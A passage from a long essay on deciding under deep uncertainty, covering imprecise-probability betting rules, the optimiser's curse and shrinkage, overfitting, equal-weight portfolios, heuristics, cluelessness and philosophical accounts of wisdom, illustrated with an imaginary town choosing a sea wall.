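| Accepted A | Refuse B | −$5 |
| Refused A | Accept B | −$7.50 |
| Refused A | Refuse B | $0 |

An agent that follows this rule would refuse either bet if offered it alone. When it knows that both are coming, it can work out that it will accept B if and only if it has accepted A. Its choice is therefore between taking both bets, for a guaranteed $5, and taking neither, so it takes both. An agent that follows the permissive rule cannot reason this way, because it cannot predict what it will do about B when the rule allows either answer.

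Elga (2012), in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*, accepted that the worst-case rule escapes his argument, but noted a strange consequence of the rule, that an agent may have to pay to avoid relevant information.

In a version of his example, the agent can bet on a fair coin, winning $15 for heads and losing $10 for tails. It wants the bet, which has an expected value of $2.50. First, though, a friend who has seen both the coin and tomorrow's weather offers to say whether they "match", meaning heads with rain or tails without it. If the friend says they match, heads becomes exactly as likely as rain, which the agent puts between 10 and 80 per cent, and the worst-case expectation of the bet is −$7.50. If the friend says they do not match, the range for heads is 20 to 90 per cent and the worst-case expectation is −$5. The agent would refuse the bet after either answer, so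 it would pay almost $2.50 to stop the friend from telling it.

This result is awkward for a theory meant to account for ignorance. An agent who assigned rain an exact probability of 45 per cent would take the bet after either answer and would lose nothing by hearing the answer first.

Mahtani objects to the replies more broadly, arguing that an agent with imprecise probabilities will bet in an unstable and unpredictable way. If so, the agent cannot count on its own later choices, which the worst-case rule requires it to do when deciding about Bet A. She allows that a defence of imprecise probabilities may still be possible, but not an easy one.

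Elga has shown that an agent with a set of priors cannot consider each choice separately and do whatever at least one prior allows. It needs a rule that settles what it will do, and every such rule seems to have an unattractive consequence. But even if his conclusion were correct, it would not help the town much, because he says that different exact probabilities may be rational on the same evidence. The town's two advisers could both have exact probabilities, as he requires, and still disagree.

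### What the rules prove

Ellsberg's choices are at least defensible, and a sensible person might use a standard other than expected value when probabilities have no basis. This challenges the argument that optimisation suffices, because that argument assumes an optimiser should maximise expected value.

Choosing without a single set of probabilities does not yet require more than intelligence. A machine can follow every rule in this section, and Robust Decision Making would be impossible without machines. An agent that finds the act with the smallest maximum regret is doing well on a given objective, just as an agent that finds the act with the highest expected value is.

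Computers can also search for possible actions. Helgeson describes a study of four connected reservoirs in Vietnam's Red River basin, where an operating plan has 176 adjustable parts. A computer searched for the best compromises between electricity, irrigation and flood protection for Hanoi, scoring each plan on each goal by its tenth-worst result in a thousand simulations. No engineer could have compared so many plans by hand. But the study found that small changes in how people stated the problem significantly changed the set of recommended plans.

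A computer could instantly apply all five of the earlier rules to the town's three walls. One rule would select the high wall, two would select the staged wall, one would allow either the low or the staged wall, and one would allow none of them. An optimiser might try to choose among the rules by testing each one on thousands of simulated decisions and keeping whichever does best. Somebody would then have to choose which decisions to simulate and whether "best" means the lowest average cost, the smallest regret or the fewest disasters. The rules cannot settle these choices, and it is an open question whether making them takes more intelligence or something else.

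## When more calculation makes a decision worse

When an optimiser tests thousands of walls, investments or decision rules and picks the one with the highest score, that option usually performs worse than its score predicted. Each score depends partly on merit and partly on luck, so picking the highest one favours options that were lucky in the test. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*.

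### The optimiser's curse

Suppose several options are equally good, and an analyst's estimate of each one's value has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of one unit. Each estimate is correct on average, but the higher of two estimates is too high three times out of four. The table shows how far, on average, the best-looking option's estimate exceeds its true value.

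| Number of options | Average overestimate of the best-looking one |
|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 2.51 |

The effect is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the true values of three options are one unit apart, the best-looking option is the best one 73 per cent of the time, and its estimate is too high by 0.54 on average. If they are two units apart, the figures are 92 per cent and 0.21. These numbers come from a correction that Smith and Winkler (2007) published after a consultant noticed a mistake in their simulation. The original article had understated the average overestimates as 0.22 and 0.05.

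In *The optimizer's curse* (2026), the statistician Andrew Gelman points out that the curse affects the estimate and not the choice. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the option that looks best is still the best bet. But its estimate tends to be too optimistic, which can spoil a later decision about whether to take that option at all. Suppose engineers draw up designs for the imaginary town's sea wall. Every design would really cost 60 million, and each cost estimate has an error with a standard deviation of 5 million. The town could instead move inland at a known cost of 50 million. With two designs, the cheaper one appears to cost about 57 million on average, so the town will probably move. With 100 designs, the cheapest appears to cost about 47.5 million on average, so the town will probably build it and pay 10 million more than it needed to.

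### Shrinking the estimates

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a prior, which pulls it towards what the analyst would have expected beforehand. When both the prior and the errors are normal, the calculation is

adjusted estimate = prior average + *w* × (estimate − prior average)

where *w* is the prior's variance divided by the sum of the prior's variance and the error's variance. (Variance is the square of the standard deviation.) An exact estimate keeps its full value, and a very unreliable one shrinks almost to the prior average.

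Suppose walls for similar towns cost 60 million on average, with a standard deviation of 10 million. The engineers estimate that a conventional wall will cost 50 million, with an error of 5 million, and that a new kind of floating barrier will cost 40 million, with an error of 20 million. For the wall, *w* is 100/(100 + 25), or 0.8, and the adjusted estimate is 52 million. For the barrier, *w* is 100/(100 + 400), or 0.2, and the adjusted estimate is 56 million. The wall is now the cheaper option, because the barrier's less reliable estimate moves further toward the average. So when some estimates are less reliable than others, the curse can affect the choice itself, and shrinking can correct it.

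If the prior is correct, the chosen design will not, on average, cost more than its adjusted estimate, however many designs were compared. Each adjusted estimate is already the average true cost of all the designs that would have produced the same original estimate, so choosing the lowest one introduces no bias.

The right prior can be hard to find. If the costs of similar projects had a standard deviation of 40 million instead of 10 million, the adjusted estimates would be about 50 million for the wall and 44 million for the barrier, and the town should build the barrier. A company that runs many similar experiments can find the right figure in its own records. Mudd and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage*, tested a method of this kind at Meta, the owner of Facebook. The method reduced the bias more than existing methods did, even when some of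 its assumptions were badly wrong. They remark that a well-motivated prior is often enough to overcome the curse, so it is vital to check the prior. The town has no records of floating barriers to check. If the engineer thinks the right figure is 10 million and the climatologist thinks it is 40 million, they are again two consistent advisers with different priors, and the council cannot use the correction to decide whom to believe.

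Some corrections don't need a prior. *Inference on Winners* (Andrews, Kitagawa and McCloskey, 2019) develops confidence intervals that account for an option having been picked because it looked best. These intervals reflect the uncertainty about the option's value more accurately, but they don't determine whether an unfamiliar option with a wide interval is a better choice than a familiar one with a narrow interval.

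### Fitting the noise

Calculation can also do harm before anyone compares options, when an analyst fits a model to past data. A complicated model can match the accidents in the data as well as the pattern, which statisticians call overfitting. They explain it by dividing the average squared error of a prediction into three parts:

expected squared error = bias² + variance + noise

Bias is how far the model's average prediction would be from the truth if the analyst refitted the model to many fresh sets of data. Variance is how much the predictions would vary from one set to the next. Noise is the variation that no model could predict.

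Suppose the town has recorded its highest tide each year for ten years and wants to predict the eleventh year's. The level is actually rising by half a centimetre a year, and the weather adds a random amount with a standard deviation of 5 cm. One analyst predicts the average of the ten readings, a second fits a straight line, and a third fits a curve that passes exactly through all ten.

| Method | Bias² | Variance | Noise | Expected squared error |
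|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 7.6 | 2.5 | 25 | 35.1 |
| Straight line | 0 | 11.7 | 25 | 36.7 |
| Curve through every point | 0 | 4.6 million | 25 | 4.6 million |

The curve fits the past perfectly, but its prediction typically misses by about 21 metres. The average predicts better than the straight line, even though it leaves out the rise in the sea and the line has exactly the right form. With so few readings, the estimate of the slope is so unreliable that leaving the slope out produces a smaller error. After thirty years of readings, the line predicts much better, with an expected squared error of 28.5 against 85.9 for the average.

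### Dividing the money equally

The best-known evidence of this effect in real decisions comes from investment. Harry Markowitz won a Nobel Prize for a method of choosing the mix of assets with the highest expected return for a given level of risk. The method requires an average return and a variance for every asset, and a measure of how each pair of assets moves together. That makes 350 numbers for 25 assets and 1,325 for 50, and an investor has to estimate them all from past returns. The alternative, known as 1/N, is to put an equal share of the money into each of N assets, which requires no estimates.

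In *Optimal Versus Naive Diversification* (2009), DeMiguel, Garlappi and Uppal compared equal division with 14 models, including Markowitz's and several extensions meant to reduce its errors, on seven datasets. They judged each model only on returns it had not used for its estimates. None was consistently better than equal division on return relative to risk, the risk-free return an investor would accept instead, or the amount of trading required. They concluded that errors in the estimates outweighed the gain from optimising. Using figures typical of the American stock market, they calculated that Markowitz's method and its extensions would need around 3,000 months of data to beat equal division with 25 assets and about 6,000 months, or 500 years, with 50.

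Gelmini and Uberti (2024), in *The equally weighted portfolio still remains a challenging benchmark*, repeated the comparison on six of the datasets with returns up to 2023. In the main version, they chose each strategy's portfolio using the previous 120 months of data, held it for one month, and then moved the window forward. The Sharpe ratio is return above a safe rate, divided by volatility. On American industries, Markowitz's method would have had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 if the returns had been known in advance. Without hindsight it scored 0.06, and equal division scored 0.22. But on a set of 24 American portfolios, sorted mainly by company size and by the ratio of book value to market value, Markowitz's method scored 0.42 and equal division 0.19. No strategy beat equal division on every dataset and measure, though more strategies than in the original study beat it on at least one dataset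 and measure.

The German psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer has made the study famous, often adding that Markowitz himself split his retirement money equally. Jason Collins used to tell the story too, but he explains in his blog post *The 1/N portfolio versus the optimal strategy* why he became less sure of it. In 2010 Mark Kritzman, Sébastien Page and David Turkington objected that the optimisers' inputs were absurd. In February 2009, for instance, American shares had lost 5.66 per cent over the previous five years by one measure, while bonds had earned about 3 per cent. No sensible investor would have expected shares to keep doing worse than bonds indefinitely. Kritzman and his colleagues found that optimised portfolios did better than equal ones when the inputs came from longer records, or even from invented but plausible expectations.

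This objection is strong. It means that the study tested Markowitz's method combined with a poor way of forming expectations, so the figure of 500 years applies only to that combination. But the objection also partly supports Gigerenzer, because the improvement came from a person's sense of what was plausible, not from more optimising. The optimiser's curse can affect the choice of research methods as well as investments. Collins also cites a 2018 paper which found that most of the reported advantages of optimised portfolios disappear after allowing for how many methods researchers had tried.

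Equal division also requires judgement. As Collins notes, an investor with two bonds and three shares has to decide whether to divide the money equally between the two asset classes or among the five holdings. Dividing by class puts half the money in shares, while dividing by holding puts 60 per cent there. Laplace's advice about equal probabilities has the same weakness, because the probabilities depend on how the possibilities are counted.

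### Gigerenzer and his Bayesian critics

Equal division is one example of a heuristic, a simple rule that reaches a decision from part of the available information. Psychologists had mostly treated heuristics as shortcuts that save effort but reduce accuracy. Gigerenzer has argued for three decades, with colleagues, that under uncertainty heuristics can also be more accurate than methods that use all the information.

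Their best-known example, take-the-best, is a rule for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure, such as which of two towns faces worse floods. The person ranks the clues by how often each has been right when it favoured one side. She starts with the best clue and moves down the list until one favours a town over the other, then chooses that town and ignores the remaining clues.

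Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2022) review this research in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*. They trace it partly to 1974, when Robyn Dawes and Bernard Corrigan showed that formulas that weight every clue equally sometimes predict better than formulas with carefully fitted weights. No heuristic works well everywhere. Its success depends on factors such as how predictable the outcome is, how much data there is, and how much the clues overlap. But Hertwig and colleagues report that simple rules are generally more likely to match or beat complex ones as uncertainty increases, which they explain by bias and variance.

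The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that simple rules would work against clever opponents, remarking that catching a ball is one problem and "catching a liar is another". Hertwig and colleagues reply that opponents make the world less predictable, which is when simple rules should do well. They add that the standard solution in game theory, the Nash equilibrium, is the best choice only against someone who is also playing it. That seems right, but a simple rule that works against strangers may also be easy for a regular opponent to exploit.

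Paula Parpart, Matt Jones and Bradley Love made a sharper challenge in *Heuristics as Bayesian Inference Under Extreme Priors* (2018). They proved that take-the-best, and a rule that counts the clues on each side, are equivalent to Bayesian inference with infinitely strong priors. Weakening the prior gives a continuous range of models, from the heuristics at one end to ordinary regression, which fits all its weights to the data, at the other. In their simulations, models in the middle did best. They concluded that discarding information is never optimal in itself, and that heuristics succeed when their built-in priors happen to resemble the world.

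The same applies to the tide readings. Predicting the average is equivalent to fitting a straight line with an infinitely strong prior that the sea is not rising, while an ordinary fit uses no prior about the slope. An analyst who fits the line and then halves its slope has an expected squared error of 31.7, lower than the 35.1 for predicting the average or the 36.7 for using the full slope.

Parpart and her colleagues seem to be right that ignoring evidence has no benefit in itself, and that an agent with a suitable prior would lose nothing by looking at all of it. But halving the slope was a good idea only because the sea was rising slowly. If it were rising by 2 cm a year, the halved line would have an expected squared error of 60, compared with 36.7 for the full line and 148.5 for the average. Gigerenzer can reply that under deep uncertainty nobody knows how strong the prior should be.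 The two sides agree that more fitting can make predictions worse. They disagree about whether to describe the remedy as a rule or as a prior, but either way someone has to find one that suits the problem.

### A theorem about when to stop thinking

The preprint *Free Energy Heuristics* (Bogdan, 2026) claims to prove that more inference can be harmful even for an agent with unlimited computing power. The proof uses active inference, a theory from neuroscience in which an agent acts to minimise a quantity called expected free energy. Roughly, this quantity is low when the agent expects to get outcomes it prefers and to learn about the state of the world. The theorem has four main assumptions.

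- The agent receives clues one at a time from a known list, and each clue is a measurement of the state with normally distributed noise.
- A single unknown number, the precision, determines how reliable the agent's prior and all its clues are. The agent knows how reliable the clues are relative to one another, and it has a prior over the precision.
- The agent treats its beliefs about the state and its beliefs about the precision as independent, which is an approximation.
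- Any movement in the agent's beliefs about the precision, away from where they started, counts as a cost.

The agent learns less about the state from each new clue than from the one before, but each clue keeps changing its beliefs about the precision. If the agent starts out unsure enough about the precision, using another clue eventually does more harm than good, and the agent should stop before it has used them all. In one of Bogdan's numerical checks, with 30 clues available, the best number to use fell from 30 to 5 as that initial uncertainty rose.

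The result depends most on the fourth assumption. Bogdan acknowledges that it would not hold if the agent maximised expected utility instead. A town that cares about floods has no reason to count the discovery that its tide gauge is unreliable as a loss. So the theorem gives a reason against further thought only for an agent that already counts such discoveries as losses.

Bogdan also proves that the agent always makes the same choice as take-the-best if each clue outweighs all the later clues combined, as with clues that are right 90, 70 and 60 per cent of the time. But in that case an agent that read every clue would make the same choice too, because the later clues could never reverse it. Stopping early therefore saves effort here but doesn't improve the decision.

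The theorem covers only a narrow kind of uncertainty, which Bogdan calls "one tractable species" of genuine uncertainty. The agent knows every possible state and every clue and is unsure only of the precision, so nothing in the model corresponds to the rain behind the wall.

The preprint also reports an experiment in which seven language models answered 45 questions at five lengths of written reasoning. On the questions meant to involve deep uncertainty, longer reasoning reduced accuracy by about 17 percentage points, with a 95 per cent interval from 8 to 25. Matched questions with definite answers showed no such drop. The effect was clear in the capable middle-sized and larger models, weaker in the two most advanced, and absent or reversed in the two weakest. Bogdan fixed the test in advance, which makes the result more credible. But the question set includes open-ended dilemmas, such as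 which of two patients should get the only ventilator, and "accuracy" on those depends on what the scorer considers a good answer. Even if the finding holds up, it could have a cause other than the one in the theorem, such as models abandoning good first answers when they reason for longer.

### Consequences nobody can trace

All these results concern errors that someone could in principle measure by waiting to see what happens, but some consequences are too remote for that. Philosophers use the term "cluelessness" for the inability to tell, even roughly, whether an act's effects over the whole future will be better or worse than those of the alternatives. For example, getting up early instead of sleeping in changes whom a person meets that day, and through them more and more later events.

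The philosopher Hilary Greaves distinguishes unknown effects that are symmetrical from those that are not. The sea wall might delay a resident's walk to work and so lead him to meet his future wife, but leaving the wall unbuilt might do the same, and there is no reason to expect either. It is reasonable to treat such effects as cancelling out. The wall might also encourage people to build houses on the low ground behind it. Over a century, that could make the town richer or put thousands more people in the way of a flood. In this case there are definite reasons on both sides and no obvious way to weigh them.

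Some philosophers believe that the long-run effects of an act matter far more than its immediate ones. If they are right, cluelessness about the long-run effects raises two difficulties. A person may never have grounds for doing one thing rather than another, and a person who tried to find such grounds would have to consider an impossible number of possibilities before making even a trivial decision. David Thorstad and Andreas Mogensen respond with the economist Herbert Simon's distinction between substantive rationality, which is choosing the right act, and procedural rationality, which is choosing in a sensible way. Someone who has no idea which act has the best consequences can still decide sensibly, and a sensible procedure will often ignore the distant future.

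This is a good answer to the worry about getting out of bed. It is less reassuring for a government whose decision may shape the next century, because people usually call a procedure sensible when it tends to produce good results, and nobody can trace the results of a decision over that long a period.

Thorstad has since applied the distinction to large institutions. In *Institutional Decision-Making Heuristics*, he discusses the Thames Estuary 2100 project, whose planners had to recommend flood defences for London that would last until the end of the century, although climate models could not reliably predict local conditions. Such planners increasingly use robust methods such as Robust Decision Making. His longer paper, *General-purpose institutional decisionmaking heuristics*, argues that these methods are heuristics for institutions, because they leave out much relevant information and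 draw only some of the conclusions that the rest would support. Like other heuristics, they also guide the work that comes before the final choice, as Helgeson had stressed.

On this reading, robust methods need not compete with expected value. Thorstad argues that those who say planners should just maximise expected utility confuse what makes an act right with how people should decide. In his analogy, the right way to treat one's children may be whatever has the best expected results, but a parent who worked those results out before each hug would be a worse parent. Similarly, a planner who uses a robust method may come closer to maximising expected utility than one who tries to calculate it. A full Bayesian model of London in 2100 would be enormously expensive and might overfit the sparse data, and most reputable consultants would refuse to build one.

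Thorstad's reply answers the objection, but he still has to show that heuristics work for institutions. He says that heuristics often maximise expected utility, and that under deep uncertainty nobody has the probabilities needed to check whether they do. Evolution and everyday experience have long tested individuals' heuristics, but Thorstad grants that institutions have to learn theirs, and robust methods are only a few decades old. He also concedes that many simple rules that suit individuals would be wrong for institutions. For example, a shopper can take the first ripe, unblemished apple under three dollars a pound, but it would be rash to buy an orchard that way.

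### Whether an optimiser can learn when to stop

The optimiser's curse and overfitting both come from taking estimates at face value. An able optimiser would instead shrink its estimates, prefer simple models when data are scarce, and stop searching when considering more options would raise its top estimate more through error than through real improvement. If intelligence is the ability to find actions that score well across many settings, an agent that does these things is more intelligent than one that does not.

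Machines can already make some decisions about how much to calculate. *Optimal Portfolio Size* (2025) describes a three-stage method for investors. The method first selects a type of strategy, then calculates how many assets to include, and finally chooses the assets. The second stage takes into account that each asset adds both an opportunity and more numbers to estimate. In tests, the smaller portfolios did substantially better than the same strategies applied to every available asset. Limiting the calculation in this way seems to involve only good optimisation.

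The method works for investors because they have long records of monthly returns, but the town has only ten tide readings. The average predicts better than the straight line only if the sea is rising by less than about 0.55 cm a year, and the estimate of that rise from ten readings has a standard error of about 0.55 cm a year. An optimiser that used those readings to decide whether to ignore the slope would often be wrong. If it compared hundreds of more elaborate methods on the same readings, luck would play an even larger part in which one came out best.

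These results therefore show a limit of naive optimisation, and where feedback is plentiful they show only that. In a decision with no comparable record, an optimiser still needs some idea of how inaccurate its estimates are, and more work on the same estimates will not provide it. A computer could design another thousand walls for the town overnight, but to know how far to trust the estimate for the cheapest one, the council would have to compare what finished walls had cost elsewhere with what the engineers had promised.

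## Wisdom as a way of relating to ignorance

A council must suspect that the engineers' promises are unreliable before it will compare them with what finished walls cost elsewhere. Philosophers have long treated this kind of suspicion as part of wisdom. Some go further and hold that a wise person need not know more than other people but deals differently with what she does not know. That claim is hard to state exactly because most simple versions have simple counterexamples.

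### Socrates and the oracle

The best-known source for the idea is Plato's *Apology*, which Harold North Fowler translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1914). At his trial, Socrates says that his friend Chaerephon once asked the oracle at Delphi whether anyone was wiser than Socrates. The priestess answered that no one was. Socrates was sure he was not wise, so he tried to prove the oracle wrong by finding someone wiser.

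Socrates first questioned a politician who had a reputation for wisdom. He decided that neither of them knew anything worth knowing, but that he had a slight advantage, because "what I do not know I do not think I know either". The poets did no better, since almost any bystander could explain their poems better than they could. The craftsmen knew many things that Socrates did not, but each assumed that skill in his craft made him wise about the most important matters too. Socrates decided that he would rather stay as he was than have both their knowledge and their folly.

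The craftsmen's mistake is the most relevant to the imaginary town, where an engineer who has been right about concrete for thirty years may feel just as sure about the sea.

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Wisdom*, Sharon Ryan examines several attempts to turn the story into a definition. The simplest is that a person is wise if and only if she believes she is not wise. This definition includes fools who know they are fools and excludes wise people who recognise their own wisdom. Another version requires a wise person to believe that she knows nothing, but Socrates granted that the craftsmen knew their crafts.

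A third version replaces humility with accuracy. A wise person believes she knows any given proposition if and only if she does know it. Ryan objects that this is too demanding, because everyone with a claim to wisdom has sometimes been wrong about what they knew. The condition is also too easy to meet, because someone who knows a few unimportant things and claims to know nothing else is perfectly accurate without being wise. Adding more knowledge does not necessarily help. In *Wisdom*, Whitcomb (2011) imagines a person who knows the exact distance between every two grains of sand on earth, and knows precisely what she does and does not know, but could still be a fool.

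The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's newer entry, *Wisdom in Contemporary Analytic Philosophy* (2026), considers a humility view limited to the deepest philosophical questions, on which people are wise to the extent that they do not believe they know the answers. But a student in her first week of philosophy may honestly admit she has no answers without being wise, and an exceptionally wise person might have found some.

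Humility also gives little guidance about what to do. Suppose the chair of the town's council understands that nobody can predict the sea. He might choose the low wall because his cousin would build it, or put off the decision until the town floods. He could defend either course by saying, truthfully, that nobody knows which wall is best. His humility gives him a reason to distrust the cost table, but he needs something else to choose a wall. Too much humility might even make him a worse adviser, since advisers need some confidence in their own judgement, as the newer entry points out.

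### Aristotle on cleverness

Aristotle's account of wisdom puts much more weight on goals. In the sixth book of the *Nicomachean Ethics*, he describes cleverness as the ability to achieve the goals we set ourselves, which is very close to what this report means by intelligence. Cleverness deserves praise if the goal is noble, and is "mere smartness" if it is not. Practical wisdom is the ability to deliberate well about what is good for people, and it requires more than cleverness. A clever bad man can calculate correctly and get what he wanted, but end up with a great evil.

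According to Aristotle, nobody can be practically wise without being good. Reasoning about what to do starts from a premise about what is best. Only a good person sees clearly what is best, because wickedness distorts people's judgment of it, and skill in the reasoning that follows will not correct a mistaken premise.

Whitcomb offers two counterexamples. One is a sage forced into heroin addiction. He can no longer act on his better judgement, so Aristotle would have to say that he has lost his virtue and with it his wisdom, although his advice is as good as ever. The other is Mephistopheles, the devil to whom Faust sells his soul. He knows what advice will give Faust a bad life, so he presumably knows what advice would give Faust a good one. Whitcomb concludes that Mephistopheles is wise but evil.

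The addict is the more convincing case, since an admirer of Aristotle can reply that Mephistopheles is only very clever about human happiness, not wise about it. Both encyclopedia entries suggest that deep evil is incompatible with wisdom if wisdom is among the highest virtues. The dispute is partly about the meaning of "wisdom", but both sides can accept that an agent with terrible goals may be excellent at reaching them.

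Someone who thinks optimisation is enough could accept it too, and say that wisdom is just intelligence with a good objective. Aristotle nearly invites this reading when he writes that virtue gives people the right goal and practical wisdom the right means. His contrast also gives the town little help, because everyone there already wants to stay dry at a reasonable cost, and the difficulty is that nobody understands the sea.

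Aristotle thought practical wisdom requires knowledge of particular facts. In his example, someone who knows that light meat is healthy, but not which meats are light, will do less good than someone who knows only that chicken is healthy. He also believed young people could be excellent mathematicians but not practically wise, because familiarity with particulars takes years. Behavioral Scientist's *How Practical Wisdom Helps Us Cope with Radical Uncertainty* makes a similar point by comparing rules to satellite navigation. When an accident blocks the road, a driver who knows the area can leave the recommended route and find another. But the driver does better because he knows more, so the example does not support the idea that wisdom is something other than knowledge.

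### Knowing how to live

Most modern philosophers of wisdom treat it as a kind of knowledge or justified belief, mainly about how to live. Grimm's *Wisdom* (2014) divides that knowledge into three parts, and Ryan has proposed the deep rationality theory. The table lists the main accounts with a possible counterexample to each.

| Account | What a wise person needs | Possible counterexample |
|---|---|---|
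| Factual knowledge | Extensive knowledge of science, history, philosophy, literature and similar subjects | A great scholar who cannot manage ordinary life |
| Knowing how to live | Knowledge of how to live well | Someone who has this knowledge and behaves recklessly |
| Knowing and succeeding | Knowledge of how to live well, and success at it | A person whose good choices keep ending in tragedy through bad luck |
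| Deep rationality | Justified beliefs about many academic subjects and about how to live rationally, a commitment to living that way, very few unjustified beliefs, and sensitivity to her own limitations | A villager who gives excellent advice and never went to school |
| Grimm's three parts | Knowledge of what matters for well-being, of where she stands in relation to it, and of a strategy for obtaining it | Confucius, if some of what he thought he knew about living well was false |

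Ryan requires justified beliefs instead of knowledge because so much ancient learning has turned out to be wrong that strictly requiring knowledge would exclude nearly all the traditional sages. Grimm has a partial answer to this problem. As O'Grady explains, Grimm distinguishes full wisdom, which probably no human being has, from being on the way to it, and his theory is about being on the way.

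Whitcomb would reject Ryan's requirement that a wise person be committed to living well. He describes a sage whose medicine makes him so depressed that he wants only to sit alone in a dark room. The man still knows how to live well and can give visitors good advice, so it seems harsh to say that he has lost his wisdom because of the medicine. Ryan replies that there is something irrational about knowing how to live well and refusing to try. Whitcomb seems right that the sage can still advise others, but Ryan's objection to how he lives also seems right, which suggests that people want more than one thing from a wise person.

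Ignorance has only a small place in these theories, appearing in Ryan's last condition and the second of Grimm's three parts. In the Evidence-Based Wisdom interview *New York City and The Love of Wisdom with Stephen Grimm*, Grimm said that some wise people do not know a lot but are aware of their limitations and try to stay within them. He counted this as a form of self-knowledge. These theories therefore give limited support to the idea that wisdom is a different way of relating to ignorance rather than having more knowledge.

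### Choosing among ways of thinking

Psychologists have developed an account of wisdom in which ignorance is much more important. In *Cultivating wisdom through metacognition*, Grossmann and Johnson (2025) argue that copying admired people or relying on habits and mental shortcuts often fails when a problem is badly defined or a decision will change the person who makes it. They recommend metacognition, which means monitoring and steering one's own thinking.

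Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2026) develop the idea in *Imagining and building wise machines*. They believe that the function of wisdom is to deal with intractable problems, which analytic techniques such as optimisation cannot solve. To tackle the problem itself, a person can use a rule of thumb, construct a story about how events will unfold, or apply a formal procedure such as a risk score. On this account, calculating expected value is one strategy among several and does not take precedence over the others.

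Having many strategies creates a new problem because they often conflict, as "look before you leap" does with "he who hesitates is lost". Johnson and colleagues therefore add a second level of strategies that manage the first in three ways.

- **Seeking inputs.** A political consultant called Ron plans for an election by imagining how it might go, including a version in which his candidate has already lost. He has to check whether he has the facts that these scenarios need.
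- **Resolving conflicts.** A cardiologist called Daphne has to decide whether to trust her own judgement or that of another knowledgeable doctor.
- **Monitoring outcomes.** A mother called Willa normally advises her quarrelling children to compromise. She would question that advice if one of them were taking advantage of the other.

Daphne, the fullest example, is world-class in her field but recognises that she does not understand a patient's symptoms. She consults a junior colleague who knows more about the patient's history. She then considers whether anything unusual about this patient makes the colleague's experience less relevant, decides that nothing does, and adopts his view. Johnson and colleagues call these steps intellectual humility, perspective seeking, context adaptability and epistemic deference.

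The example shows why humility has to come with other abilities. If Daphne had only noticed that a normally reliable method had stopped working, her patient would have gone untreated. But an optimiser would also have consulted the colleague, who had evidence that Daphne lacked and could share it in a few minutes. An optimiser might not have noticed that the method had stopped working, and the example does not explain how Daphne did.

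Another difficulty is that the definition makes optimisation insufficient by stipulation. Johnson and colleagues do give independent reasons to think that there are problems for which optimisation is insufficient, but they include problems that are merely too large to compute, and a faster computer could turn some of those into ordinary ones.

*A Dual Process Theory Perspective on the Role of Radical Uncertainty*, a commentary on the 2025 article, examines it using dual-process theory, which distinguishes fast, automatic thinking from slow, deliberate thinking. The commentary separates four sources of good decisions: accurate baseline strategies, the ability to detect errors, knowledge of the relevant rules, and the ability to apply them. It then considers how radical uncertainty affects each one.

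This division is helpful because metacognition mostly improves the second source. A doctor whose first impression of a common illness is wrong may notice that a symptom does not fit, then remember and apply the rule for calculating the probability of a disease from a test result. In a radically uncertain case, she may also sense that something is wrong but have no rule to apply. She may not even sense it, since people usually notice an error by comparing an answer with a standard, which is also missing here. Metacognition may therefore be hardest in the cases where Grossmann and Johnson most want people to use it.

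### Judgement before calculation

In *Choose Wisely* (2025), the psychologist Barry Schwartz and the philosopher Richard Schuldenfrei argue more broadly against treating calculation as the standard of rational choice. They argue that most of the work of making a decision comes before anyone can calculate.

*What It Takes to Make Good Decisions*, an extract from the book in Behavioral Scientist, compares a believer in rational choice theory to a small child whose playhouse is too dark. Her mother says light comes from flipping a switch, so the child hangs a spare switch on the playhouse wall and flips it. A switch in the main house works only because of the wiring and the power station behind it. Similarly, a calculation works only if someone has already framed the problem well, which means deciding which options and features count and what the numbers stand for.

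Schwartz illustrates this with a graduate who has six job offers. She makes a spreadsheet with columns for features such as salary, location and colleagues. In each column she enters how much the feature matters, how good each job is in that respect, and how likely the job is to live up to her expectations. The computer then calculates which job is best. Schwartz approves of the spreadsheet as a way to avoid overlooking things, but thinks adding up the scores is a mistake. Nearly every number is a rough judgement, and good colleagues are not valuable in the same way as a good salary.

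In the Clearer Thinking podcast interview *Beyond the assumption that humans are rational* (2025), Schwartz gave another example of framing. The journalist Michael Pollan once bought a young cow and recorded what it cost to raise it for the supermarket. The resulting price per pound of beef left out the taxes that subsidise the cow's corn, the illnesses made harder to treat by giving cattle antibiotics, and the foreign policy that secures the oil for fertiliser. Leaving out all such remote effects makes the calculation misleading, but it would be impossible to include every one. Schwartz thinks a wise policymaker includes some of them, and that no formula will determine which.

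The host, Spencer Greenberg, argued on the theory's behalf that an ideally rational agent could always say which of two things it preferred, and that enough of these choices would imply a value for everything. Schwartz answered that someone has to decide which pairs to offer, and that choosing between them may change the person's preferences. Greenberg also said governments have to trade money against lives when they decide which safety features cars must have. Schwartz agreed, but said officials should remember that putting both on one scale distorts them.

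That concession matters because a town choosing a sea wall is in the same position as the officials. It has to compare drownings with taxes, since whatever it builds will reflect some comparison. A defender can add that an explicit number, unlike an unstated judgement, lets residents see the comparison and object to it.

Schwartz also claims that the theory leaves no room for rejecting a result that looks unacceptable after the calculation. This is true of someone who uses a spreadsheet mechanically, but not of someone who follows Savage's practice of revising judgements that clash. The claim about framing is stronger, because neither Savage's axioms nor faster arithmetic would have put trapped rain in the climatologist's table. But good framing is not obviously different from intelligence, because someone who often thinks of the right option or an overlooked drawback will score well on many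 objectives.

### Values that do not compare and values that change

Two kinds of decision make it even harder to treat the objective as given. The first involves incommensurable values, which people cannot measure on a common scale. Suppose moving the town inland would mean giving up its old harbour, and a councillor cannot say whether keeping the harbour matters more than saving 20 million. If she valued the two equally, she would prefer saving 21 million to keeping the harbour. But she may be just as unable to decide at 21 million, in which case she did not value them equally at 20. Since she neither prefers one option nor considers them equal, her preferences violate completeness, the axiom that Savage needed.

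The councillor might know everything relevant about the harbour and about money, have thought about both for years, and still have no exact price for the harbour. A defender of the optimiser can say that she has a price and has not worked it out yet. That will be true of some people, and more thought will help them, but it would be odd to insist that it must be true of someone who already knows and has thought this much. She will have to choose in the end, and her choice will at most set a limit on the price.

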